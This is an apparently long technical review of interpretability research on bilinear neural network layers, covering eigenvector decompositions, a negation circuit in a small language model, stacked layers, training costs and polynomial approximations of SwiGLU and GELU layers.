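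Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer bilinear network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. It reached about 85 percent accuracy, 1.9 percentage points below a ReLU network of the same depth. Removing about 70 percent of the hidden dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing 90 percent reduced it only slightly. The remaining input patterns included edges and rough digit shapes.

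The network had biases, which let a layer pass features on linearly. In the first two layers, terms that multiply a feature by the constant made up about 90 percent of the size of the interaction matrices. These layers therefore mostly add features together, and the third layer does more of the multiplying. An architecture built for multiplication may thus use it sparingly, but this network still needs it, since a purely linear model reaches only 23 percent on this dataset.

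Dooms and colleagues found the low dimension only when they analyzed the network as a whole. When they decomposed each layer separately, their measure of effective dimension for the connections between layers ranged from 83 to 229. It ranged from 2 to 13 when they took the other layers into account. Analyzing one layer alone can therefore make a network look more complicated than it is.

These image studies share several authors. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, by Abohwo and Mosen (2025), who are outside that group, repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST analysis on a modified gated layer. Its gate function is roughly z/(1 + 0.5|z|), which keeps the sign of z and grows more slowly than a straight line. The top eigenvectors again resembled the classes. Averaged over five runs, their cosine similarity with those of a bilinear network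 was about 0.95, and no compared pair fell below 0.5.

This agreement is closer than what Pearce and colleagues found between two runs of the same bilinear network. The difference may come from the training setup, which included stronger input noise. A fixed interaction matrix leaves out the gate function, so the modified layer's eigenvectors describe its weights exactly but its outputs only approximately. Abohwo and Mosen also tested a language model, but they only compared its performance and did not look for circuits.

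Nema and colleagues propose a reason why training might produce separable interactions. Suppose the ideal interaction matrix is a sum of terms whose directions are at right angles, where term i has size sᵢ. If a bilinear network's matrix has the same directions and its current sizes are cᵢ, gradient descent in small steps changes them according to

dcᵢ/dt = −rᵢ(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where rᵢ is a non-negative rate that depends on the current weights along that term. Each size moves towards its own target without disturbing the others. If the target for one term changes to zero, the network can unlearn it separately. In the synthetic task with two interactions that shared an input, Nema and colleagues retrained the networks on only one of them. The bilinear network lost almost all trace of the other within 500 steps and kept the first intact, while the ReLU network unlearned it more slowly.

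The derivation assumes that the network starts from small weights and that training directly reduces the squared difference between the two matrices. It also assumes that the terms are orthogonal, which features in superposition are not.

Nema and colleagues' results on modular addition are harder to interpret. They measured how evenly each network's outputs spread over the possible frequencies, using an entropy that equals 4.57 for the exact addition table modulo 97. The bilinear network scored about 3.5 and the ReLU network below 2, which they take as a sign that the ReLU network memorized a few frequencies. But the ReLU transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied also used only a handful of frequencies, and it correctly answered almost all the sums left out of its training data, so a low entropy doesn't show that a network has failed to learn addition.

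### The "not-good" circuit

The best-known result in a language model concerns negation. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers and examined how the input features produce one output feature in layer 4.

The feature is active on words such as "not," "never" and "wasn't," and it promotes positive words such as "good," "safe" and "nice" as the next word. Pearce and colleagues call it the not-good feature because it makes phrases like "not good" more likely. A second feature, not-bad, is active on the same kind of word but promotes "bad," "hurt" and "sad." Their directions are nearly opposite (cosine −0.975), so the two features amount to opposite ends of one scale.

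Pearce and colleagues first expressed the interaction matrix for not-good in terms of the input features and examined the 15 largest interactions. Two groups of features stood out, one that promotes negative words and one that is active on negations. Pairs with one feature from each group have large positive coefficients, while the squares of individual features have negligible ones. A feature that promotes positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction. The layer therefore pushes towards "good" when the story has made "bad" likely and the current word is "not," but adds almost nothing when only one of these conditions holds.

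They compare this to an AND gate. These interactions are far larger than typical ones, whose coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.004.

The eigenvalues show the same structure. One is 0.62, another is −0.66, and the others are much smaller. For comparison, a random 512 × 512 symmetric matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.004 would have eigenvalues of at most about 0.18 in magnitude.

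A product of two features should produce such a pair of opposite eigenvalues, with each feature lying midway between the two eigenvectors. Let a be the strength with which the stream favors negative words and b the strength of negation. If the two directions are at right angles and exactly midway between the eigenvectors, the pair contributes

0.62 (a + b)²/2 − 0.66 (a − b)²/2 = 1.28ab − 0.02a² − 0.02b².

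With a = 1 and b = 0, this is −0.02, because the two squares almost cancel. With a = b = 1 it is 1.24. Both results are consistent with AND. But with a = 2 and b = 1 it is 2.46, so the formula, unlike AND, predicts that a stream favoring negative words twice as strongly will produce about twice as much not-good.

Because opposite eigenvalues can also arise without an interaction between two features, the positions of the features are what identify the product. When Pearce and colleagues compared the input features with the two eigenvectors, the sentiment features activated both about equally, as the formula requires, and adding a negation feature strongly activated the positive one. (Their explanation calls these sentiment features positive at this point, apparently by mistake.)

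Two directions they obtained without an SAE were in the same places: the difference between the vectors that score "bad" and "good" as next words, and the layer's input when "not" is the first word of a text. This makes it less likely that the circuit is an artifact of the input SAE.

The researchers then predicted the strength of not-good on text using only the two large eigenvectors. The prediction had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual strength, and 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active. A straight-line fit to the prediction therefore accounts for 44 and 58 percent of the variation (the squares of the correlations). The two eigenvectors capture much of when and how strongly the feature appears, but the other 510 eigenvectors and the SAE's selection of the 30 strongest features also matter a good deal.

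Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. The SAE for the layer has 2,048 features, so a clear explanation of two of them is weak evidence about the rest.

They also did not intervene in the circuit. Part of such a test would be redundant for a bilinear layer, because the weights already determine how the reading along not-good changes if one doubles the strength of negation in the layer's input and leaves everything else unchanged. But the weights do not show whether later layers use that reading, or whether the model would stop predicting "good" after "not" without the two eigenvectors. Removing the eigenvectors and measuring the model's next-word probabilities would answer both questions.

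### How many eigenvectors does a language feature need?

Pearce and colleagues also tested many output features in three models: the TinyStories model and two bilinear transformers with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. In each model, they took a layer about two thirds of the way through and predicted each SAE feature's strength from its largest eigenvectors.

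The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. Low correlations occurred mainly for features that were never very strong. By this measure, the strongest outputs depend on far fewer directions than the layers' size would allow.

The correlations cover only tokens where the output feature was active, so they leave out false alarms, where the eigenvectors predict a strong activation but the SAE feature is inactive. Pearce and colleagues say they made this choice because noise dominates when features are inactive, and they report that correlations are generally lower there. Anyone who wanted to predict from the weights when a feature appears would also have to account for tokens where it is inactive.

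The averages also don't show how many features come from products. A single eigenvector computes the square of one reading, but a feature can correlate strongly with that square and still be a product. If a and b were independent and normally distributed, the product ab would have a correlation of 0.71 with its positive eigenvector's contribution. Adding a second eigenvector, whose eigenvalue has the opposite sign, would raise the correlation to 1. Distinguishing squares from products would require sorting the features by the signs of their leading eigenvalues and checking where the input features lie, as Pearce and colleagues did for not-good.

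The results also depend heavily on the SAE. On layer 12 of the largest model, the researchers trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and predicted the strengths of the SAEs' features from two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
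| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The second row measures how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real output. Both standard measures of SAE quality change little, while the mean correlation more than triples. The layer and its weights are the same for all five SAEs, and only the output directions differ. Whether a few eigenvectors are enough therefore depends on the choice of output directions as well as on the layer.

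A favorable explanation is that longer training moves the SAE's features closer to the directions that the layer writes to. An arbitrary output direction mixes contributions from thousands of hidden units, so there is no reason to expect its interaction matrix to have only a few large eigenvalues. With short training, the features split into a group with high correlations and a group with low ones. The split disappeared as training continued, which would fit features settling on the right directions at different times. If this explanation is right, the correlation could be used to test an SAE without relying on reconstruction.

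But nobody has an independent list of the layer's true features to check this against. The mean was also still rising when training stopped. These SAEs had dictionaries four times as large, relative to the layer, as those used for the sentiment circuit, so the correlations may differ for the smaller SAEs.

All three language models are small. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with 500 million parameters that combine bilinear layers with a modified form of attention. The post compares their performance with that of standard models but leaves open whether circuits like not-good exist at that size.

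### A maze-solving agent

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the method to an agent that learns by trial and error to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. Its network uses convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. A bilinear convolution multiplies the outputs of two such filters at each position, so the eigenvectors of its interaction matrices are also small filters, called eigenfilters. Agents with bilinear layers performed about as well as those with ReLU in four games.

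To find the filters relevant to cheese, the researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier on the network's activations, using 2,000 mazes with cheese at a fixed position and 2,000 without. They split the probe into output directions and decomposed the preceding bilinear convolution for the most important one. The top positive eigenfilter responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other patterns without eliminating the response to the cheese, and again neither filter made sense alone.

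It is less clear that the bilinear layers detect the cheese. The probes were already almost perfect on the first layer's output, since the cheese is visible in the image. They were much worse on the outputs of the gated convolutions alone, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms) between 0 and 69 percent. Most of the information the later probes used had probably bypassed these layers unchanged.

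Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenvectors and let the agent play. In the convolutions, keeping two eigenfilters per output channel fully restored its performance. This had to happen because each channel is the product of two readings, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues and keeping two eigenfilters removes nothing. With only one per channel, the agent still solved mazes but took more steps, so the channels did need both eigenfilters.

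The test on the last fully connected layer is more informative. The interaction matrices for the agent's actions had many sizable eigenvalues, but keeping one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate near 100 percent. The success rate is an insensitive measure here, because the agent could still reach the cheese, though more slowly, after the researchers removed the entire last convolution.

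Oozeer and colleagues were less successful when they tried to read eigenvectors without any data. They report significant difficulties and found that the examples that most strongly activated an eigenvector tended not to be informative. The clear strokes of MNIST may therefore be a favorable case, and more complicated networks may require probes or other known output directions.

### Detecting a change from the weights

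Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define a tensor similarity for comparing two bilinear networks without interpreting their eigenvectors. It is computed from the weights and equals the cosine between the two networks' functions for normally distributed inputs. Changes to the weights that leave the function the same do not affect it.

They tested it by planting a backdoor in an SVHN classifier. Partway through training, they added a small black diamond to 10 percent of the images and labeled those images as 9. The network learned to classify 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81 percent. They then compared copies of the network saved before and after the change. In the table, a larger gap means that a measure separates the two groups more clearly.

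| Measure | Images needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs on ordinary images | ordinary | 0.09 |
| Similarity of outputs on images with the diamond | with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | none | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | none | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | none | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detects the change without that knowledge and identifies the affected digit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 8, added the 9, and later removed it again. The similarity for the 9 output grouped the network after removal with the networks that had never been trained on a 9. Continued training on unchanged data did not register as a new function, so the measure does not respond to every weight update.

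The backdoor test still needs a copy of the network from before the attack, so someone who has only the finished model can't run it. A low similarity also doesn't show that a change is harmful or what triggers it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they showed they could detect changes more thoroughly than they showed they could identify the components responsible.

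## What happens when bilinear layers are stacked in a transformer?

In a stack of bilinear layers, later layers multiply features that are already products. The weights still determine the coefficient of every product, but in deeper stacks the products include more feature strengths and the number of coefficients grows very quickly.

### Two layers and two features

Suppose the stream contains two features with strengths a and b, and a first bilinear layer writes their product ab along a third direction at right angles to both. Leave normalization out for now. The layer adds to the stream without replacing what is there, so the second layer can read a, b and ab. If one of its units has a gate weight that picks up a and ab, and a linear weight that picks up b and ab, it computes

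(a + ab)(b + ab) = ab + a²b + ab² + a²b².

The degree of a term is the number of strengths it multiplies, counting repeats, so these terms have degrees 2, 3, 3 and 4. Without the residual connection, the second layer would receive only ab, and the unit would output only a²b².

The largest term depends on the feature strengths. At a = b = 0.1, the four terms are 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the unit mostly computes ab. At a = b = 2, they are 4, 8, 8 and 16, and the largest is a²b². A researcher who tested this unit only on weak features would mistake it for a simple product.

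Each additional bilinear layer can double the highest degree, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, or 64 for six layers. With 512 stream entries, a polynomial of degree up to 2 has 131,841 coefficients per output, which rises to about 2.9 billion at degree 4 and about 10^86 at degree 64. Six layers with 2,048 units each have only about 19 million weights, and these determine all the coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly describe how a single tensor for the whole stack would have 2^L + 1 axes, but storing it as a chain of the layers' own tensors takes space proportional only to the number of layers.

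### Adding attention

In a transformer, the attention heads write to the stream before the MLP layer reads it. Sharkey worked out what this means for a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer, extending a method that others had developed for models with attention only. Let e be the embedding of the current token (the vector with which its stream starts) and h₁, h₂, … the outputs of the heads. A bilinear unit then computes

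(g · e)(v · e) + Σᵢ (g · hᵢ)(v · e) + Σᵢ (g · e)(v · hᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ (g · hᵢ)(v · hⱼ).

In the first term, both readings come straight from the current token. In the second, the gate reading comes through a head and the linear reading comes straight from the token, and the third is the reverse. In the last, both come through heads, which may be the same head or different ones. With eight heads, the four terms expand into 1 + 8 + 8 + 64 = 81 products. A unit that combined the current word "not" with a gloomy mood copied from earlier words would use the second or third term.

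Each head multiplies each token's embedding by a fixed matrix and an attention weight, then sums the results. The interaction between two earlier words is therefore a coefficient, determined by the model's weights, multiplied by two attention weights. If one head gives the first word an attention weight of 0.5 and another gives the second word 0.2, the interaction is one tenth of the coefficient.

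Sharkey leaves the expansion for two or more layers to the reader as a lengthy exercise. It is lengthy because the number of terms grows rapidly with depth. With eight attention heads per block, the stream at a token after the first block is a sum of 90 parts: the embedding, eight head outputs and 81 products. Each head in the second block can carry all 90 parts, so the input to the second bilinear layer has 810 parts, and each of its units computes 656,100 products. In the third block, each unit computes about 35 trillion. Most of these products may be negligible, but an interpreter cannot tell in advance from the expansion which ones are.

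### What softmax and normalization leave outside

Sharkey's expansion treats the attention weights as given numbers. In a standard transformer, these weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the sum of the results. No finite polynomial can reproduce this, so computing the full coefficients requires running the model on a text. The coefficients then explain what the MLP layer does with the information it receives from the attention heads, but not why the heads attended to particular tokens.

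His equations also contain no normalization. RMSNorm is a smaller obstacle than softmax, because a bilinear unit divides by the stream's length twice, once in each reading, and the square root disappears. For a stream vector h with d entries, a layer's output along a chosen direction is

d · hᵀQh / ‖h‖²,

a ratio of two quadratic polynomials. A stack of such layers is still a ratio of polynomials, but once everything is over a common denominator the numerator can reach degree 3^L, or 729 for six layers. Every feature in the stream also enters the denominator, so no coefficient describes a pair of features in isolation.

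Dooms and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing each input by a single average length instead of its own length. After training, they merged that average into a neighboring weight matrix.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace softmax attention with bilinear attention, in which the attention weight is the product of two scores. Each score multiplies two token vectors, so the weight has degree 4, and multiplying it by a value vector raises the degree to 5. The bilinear layer that follows doubles this to 10. Each block can therefore multiply the degree by 10, so six blocks reach a degree of up to one million.

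The change seems to reduce training efficiency by a tolerable amount at moderate size. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs found that a model of about 500 million parameters with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4 percent more batches of text than a standard one to reach the same loss. The bilinear attention accounted for nearly all of this increase. The bilinear version also had about 10 percent more parameters. It did much worse in smaller models, which he suspects was due to settings tuned for softmax. He estimates that the bilinear version could be anywhere from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better. His models still normalize the vectors that produce the attention scores, which he says does not fit the tensor form.

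*TensorLens* (2026) expresses an entire standard transformer, including softmax, normalization and ordinary activations, as a linear operator, but each text needs its own operator. This operator is a tensor with four axes, and each value in it measures how much one entry of an input token's vector influences one entry of an output token's vector. For 100 tokens with 512 entries each, the tensor has about 2.6 billion values.

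### χ-nets

Dooms and colleagues designed the χ-net (short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network"), a stack of bilinear layers without attention, so that they could analyze the whole network with linear algebra. A square is not linear in its input, but a product is linear in each of its two factors, so they treat a bilinear layer as a function of two inputs that are both set to the same vector.

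In a three-layer network, the top layer takes two copies of the second layer's output. Each of those copies requires two copies of the first layer's output, and each of those requires two copies of the image. The network can be drawn as a tree with eight copies of the image at the bottom. Every operation in the tree is linear in each of its inputs separately, though running the network doesn't require building the tree.

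Without further changes, such a network could express only terms of degree 8. Dooms and colleagues consider this harmful because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms. Biases preserve these terms by appending a constant 1 to the input, much as a residual connection would.

Their algorithm simplifies a trained χ-net in three steps. Starting at the input, it first splits each layer into a part whose output directions are at right angles to each other and equally scaled, and a remainder that it merges into the next layer. It then finds, for each connection between layers, the directions that contribute most to the tensor of the whole network. Finally, it removes the least important directions. The second step matters because a layer can have a large output along a direction that later layers barely use, and an analysis of that layer alone would rank the direction highly. This is why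 their house-number classifier looked so much simpler when they analyzed it as a whole.

All copies of a layer in the tree are identical, so the algorithm processes each layer only once. Its running time is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width. Going from the classifier's width of 256 to Llama 2 7B's width of 4,096 would multiply the time per layer by 65,536. The algorithm guarantees a limit on how much a truncation changes the network's tensor, but not on how much it raises the loss.

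Because the first two layers were mostly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the third layer's top eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels, and the results looked like digits. Individual predictions were sometimes more complicated. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported 9. The model still narrowly favored 3 because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9, so a list of the strongest features would have suggested the wrong answer.

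The classifier is also a mild test of depth, as the accuracies of networks with one to four layers show.

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A single bilinear layer performs within 1.6 percentage points of three layers on this task, so a network gains little from building complicated products across layers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain multilayer interactions that are harder to interpret.

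### Polynomials learned from a prompt

The need for depth is clearer in theoretical work on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) studies transformers with linear attention, which omits softmax. Each prompt contains n examples of an unknown quadratic function of d variables, followed by a new input at which the model has to predict the function's value.

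Linear attention alone provably can't beat the best linear prediction, however many layers it has. A stack of L such layers computes a polynomial of degree 3^L in the prompt as a whole, but the output stays linear in the new input. A high degree therefore doesn't guarantee that a network computes the products a task requires.

If a bilinear layer comes before the attention layer, one block is enough to fit a quadratic function to the examples. The bilinear layer computes every product of two variables, and the attention layer then fits a linear function of those products by one step of gradient descent. Four variables give 15 features, counting the constant and the variables themselves. If the residual stream is wide enough to hold them all, some choice of weights gives an expected squared error of 17/n for n examples, or 0.085 for 200. If the stream has room for only 12 features, the error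 is at least 3, one for each missing feature, whatever kind of MLP layer is used.

Stacking several blocks can avoid this limit. In the proof's construction, each block computes some of the products, uses them to improve the prediction, and makes room for the next block to compute others. For d variables, a width of 2d + 1 is then enough. With 20 variables, that is 41, whereas a single block would need 231. The same width also suffices for polynomials of higher degree, because a second bilinear layer can multiply products from the first to produce terms of degree 4.

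In experiments with four variables and a width of 12, trained networks with several blocks learned the quadratic functions. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan then tested a cubic function on ten-layer networks. In one version, they fixed some weights at zero so that each bilinear layer could multiply only the original variables, not earlier products. This version still learned from the quadratic part but failed on the cubic terms, while the unrestricted network did much better. This is good evidence that trained bilinear layers use the products computed by earlier layers when the task requires it.

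Even this simple setting poses two problems for interpretation. First, the best bilinear layer for a single block is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so its outputs can be arbitrary mixtures of the products, with none equal to a single product. Second, in the multi-block construction, no single layer computes the whole function. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how best to divide the computation among layers.

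### Small to store, too large to expand

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose that the best explanation of a model is the shortest one that matches its computation to within a chosen tolerance. An explanation's length includes its parts, the wiring between them and the effort of relating each part to human concepts. Splitting a network into simpler parts makes each part shorter to describe but adds wiring, and they warn that nobody can mentally combine the interactions in an exponentially large diagram.

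By this standard, the full polynomial fails after very few layers. In the comments on his post, Riggs agrees that expanding a bilinear transformer term by term would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. The chain of layer tensors avoids this growth, but it contains the same information as the weights, and researchers still have to find meaningful parts in it.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two networks without building their full tensors. They compute a table of inner products between the networks' first layers, use it to compute the table for the second layers, and continue to the output. They applied this method to 101 copies of a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, saved at different points in its training on a large text collection. They found several distinct phases of training, while other measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest.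 In a post about the work, they say they did not explore what had changed between the phases.

In the discussion below that post, one of the researchers explains that the χ-net method simplifies the chain by leaving fewer directions per layer, but the connections between layers are dense, so later features remain hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions could make the connections sparser, but the method requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, which limits how much rotation can help. The sparse early layers of the house-number classifier may therefore be an exception.

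Gauderis and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of steps, each involving only a few variables, and they expect the connections in a good explanation to stay manageable for the same reason. The theorem guarantees that such a breakdown exists, but not that training produces one, that an algorithm can recover it from the weights, or that a person would recognize what its steps represent. Their paper contains no experiments and leaves using tensor networks for this purpose to future work. None of these studies has traced an exact circuit through several layers of a language model.

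## Can the analysis be used on models built with SwiGLU or GELU?

The coefficients in the last three sections are exact only for bilinear layers, but widely used language models have SwiGLU or GeGLU layers, or ungated GELU layers in older models. To work around this, researchers have trained models with bilinear layers or converted existing models to use them, approximated existing layers with polynomials, and looked for quadratic features in the activations without changing the layers.

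### What a bilinear layer costs

Developers would have little reason to adopt bilinear layers if they made models much worse. The oldest evidence from transformers on whether they do is Shazeer's 2020 comparison. He trained models of matched size to fill in missing stretches of web text and measured their loss on held-out text.

| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
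| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

After the longer training, the bilinear layer beat ReLU by 0.029 and SwiGLU beat it by 0.041, so multiplication without any activation function gave about 70 percent of SwiGLU's advantage. Repeated short runs of the same layer had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.010, so the lead over ReLU is probably real, but the difference between bilinear and ReGLU may not be.

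The results after fine-tuning were less clear. The bilinear model had the highest share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. It scored between the ReLU and SwiGLU models on SuperGLUE and tied with the ReLU model on GLUE, which are both collections of language tasks.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison for next-word prediction, using six-layer models with about 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories.

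| Loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6 percent fewer epochs to reach the bilinear model's final loss. When trained for equal time, the three layers reached about the same loss, presumably because the activation function makes each step slower. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change this result, so the first row is the more reliable comparison. Its gap of 0.016 nats means the bilinear model assigns about 1.6 percent less probability to the correct next word.

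They report the same pattern at every size they tried, but children's stories are an easy test. Riggs's models with 500 million parameters are more informative, and there the change to attention caused nearly all of the small increase in training text. The bilinear layer itself thus seems to need little extra training text up to that size. Current frontier models are far larger, and a developer would want a comparison closer to that scale before giving up SwiGLU.

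### Why the multiplication helps training

Lyu and colleagues attribute part of gated layers' advantage to the linear reading, which bilinear layers also have. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, a table K with one entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, computed on the two examples. If the entry is large, a training step that changes the output on one example also changes it on the other.

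Multiplying each hidden unit by a linear reading changes the entry for examples i and j to approximately

Kᵢⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ) / d,

where d is the number of entries in an input. For random inputs with entries of typical size 1, the new factor is close to 1 when an example is paired with itself. For two different examples its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.04 for d = 512. The network can then correct its output on one example with less effect on the others. Put differently, the cosine between two gradients shrinks by a factor equal to the cosine between the two inputs. If the inputs are 60 degrees apart, a gradient cosine of 0.8 drops to 0.4.

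This affects some errors more than others. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and each training step multiplies the error along it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1, a ReLU network has eigenvalues 5 and 0.1, and a ReGLU network has 2 and 0.3. After one step, the first error has fallen by half in the ReLU network and by a fifth in the ReGLU network. After 100 steps, the first error is negligible in both, but 37 percent of the second remains in the ReLU network and 5 percent in the ReGLU network.

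Lyu and colleagues saw this crossing in two-layer networks trained on random data and on MNIST, where the ungated network led at first and the gated one overtook it. They also saw it when comparing GELU with GeGLU and SiLU with SwiGLU. The crossing was less pronounced at higher learning rates. They prove that for n random inputs, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows like n/d for ReLU but only like n/d² for ReGLU. A lower ratio means fewer steps to reach a given error. Gating also lowered the ratio in GPT-2 and a vision transformer.

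The derivation of the extra factor works with any activation function or none. With no activation function, it compares a bilinear layer with a purely linear one, so it doesn't predict how bilinear layers compare with ReLU or SwiGLU layers. Shazeer's numbers are better evidence for that comparison. The kernel analysis also assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values, so it can explain faster training but not which products of features a network learns.

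### Converting a trained model

One can also train a model with SwiGLU and remove the sigmoid afterwards, by lowering the parameter β in Swish from 1 to 0. Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, which its developers had trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of web text and then trained for another 280 million. They also trained a control copy on the same kind of text with β fixed at 1.

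The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 nats above the control's, so it gave the correct next token about 5 percent less probability. The gap was still shrinking at that point. The conversion used one GPU and about 0.013 percent as much text as the original training.

An earlier run, which Pearce and colleagues describe in *Weight-based Decomposition*, shows why the control matters.

| TinyLlama-1.1B | Additional training | Validation loss |
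|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Converted to bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Converted to bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |

After 105 million tokens of additional training, the converted TinyLlama was 0.156 nats worse than the SwiGLU model with the same additional training. The SwiGLU model had stopped improving by then, but the converted model kept improving and was 0.060 nats behind at 500 million tokens. The converted model seems to beat the original TinyLlama only because the additional training used a different mix of text, and both versions improved as they adapted to it.

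In this run, lowering β gradually and setting it to zero at once led to the same loss after 105 million tokens. The gradual path may therefore matter less than the retraining that accompanies it. At a gate pre-activation of −4, setting β to zero changes the activation from −0.07 to −2, and most gates in current models are closed at any given token. Units that used to contribute almost nothing then make large contributions, and the weights have to change to compensate.

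Low loss is therefore weak evidence that the converted model works like the original. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it. If the bilinear version is the one in use, the interaction matrices describe it exactly, apart from what normalization and attention add. But someone trying to understand the original TinyLlama would be analyzing a different model that predicts text almost as well.

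Pearce and colleagues measured the converted model's loss but did not decompose its layers, so it is unknown whether it contains circuits as clear as the negation circuit in their TinyStories model. The interventions on bilinear weights, such as the adversarial masks for digits and the truncated maze agent, all used networks that were bilinear from the start. A useful test would be to find a circuit in the converted model, remove its input directions from both the converted and original models, and check whether their predictions change in the same way.

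### Approximating a layer by a polynomial

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg approximate a trained layer with a polynomial, without changing the layer's weights. They choose the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error, assuming the inputs are normally distributed. Any linear projection of such an input is also normally distributed, so they can compute the best coefficients from the weights without running the network. The method works for both standard and gated layers, and for polynomials of any degree.

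A single GELU unit shows how the fit works. If its reading z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the closest quadratic is

GELU(z) ≈ 0.07 + 0.5z + 0.21z².

The coefficient of z is the average slope of GELU over the inputs, and the coefficient of z² is half its average second derivative. The fitted curve bends only about half as much as the earlier approximation near zero, because the average includes larger inputs, where GELU is almost straight. For a unit whose input is a + b, the fit therefore contains a product term of 0.42ab, whereas the expansion for weak features gives 0.8ab. Both describe the unit correctly, the fit for typical inputs and the expansion for small ones.

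The same calculation gives the share of the output's variance that polynomials of each degree explain. For the SwiGLU unit in the table, the gate and linear readings are independent, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Unit | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 97% | 97% |
| GELU | 72% | 98% | 98% |
| SwiGLU | 12% | 82% | 99.6% |

Quadratics fit ReLU and GELU units well, but most of the fit comes from the linear term, which contains no interactions. The SwiGLU unit's output comes mostly from interactions, and a quadratic misses almost a fifth of its variance. Adding cubic terms would capture nearly all of the rest, but a residual stream of 512 entries has about 22.5 million distinct cubic terms per output, compared with 131,328 quadratic ones.

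Belrose and Rigg report that quadratic approximations of their trained networks explained over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs. The fit was better early in training, which they take as evidence that networks start out simple and become more complex. They also used the approximations to construct adversarial examples, which is some causal evidence because it means that directions found in the polynomial can change the original network's behavior.

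If x and −x are equally likely, the best quadratic fit to a SwiGLU layer has an interaction matrix exactly half that of the bilinear layer with the same weights. By the earlier identity for SiLU, each unit's output is half the bilinear product plus a term that changes sign when x does. These two terms are uncorrelated, and a quadratic can match the first exactly. All of the error comes from the second, which the fit replaces with a linear term (0.21 times the linear reading for the unit in the table).

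Trained language models do not have such balanced inputs, because most of their gates are closed. Suppose the gate reading has a mean of −1 instead of 0, with the same spread, so that 84 percent of readings are negative. The best coefficient for the product then falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the quadratic explains only 54 percent of the variance. Treating the layer as half a bilinear one would overstate this unit's interaction by a factor of almost three. The factor would differ for units with other average gate readings, so the errors would not cancel when the units are added up. The coefficients of a SwiGLU layer thus depend on the inputs as well as the weights, a problem bilinear layers were supposed to avoid.

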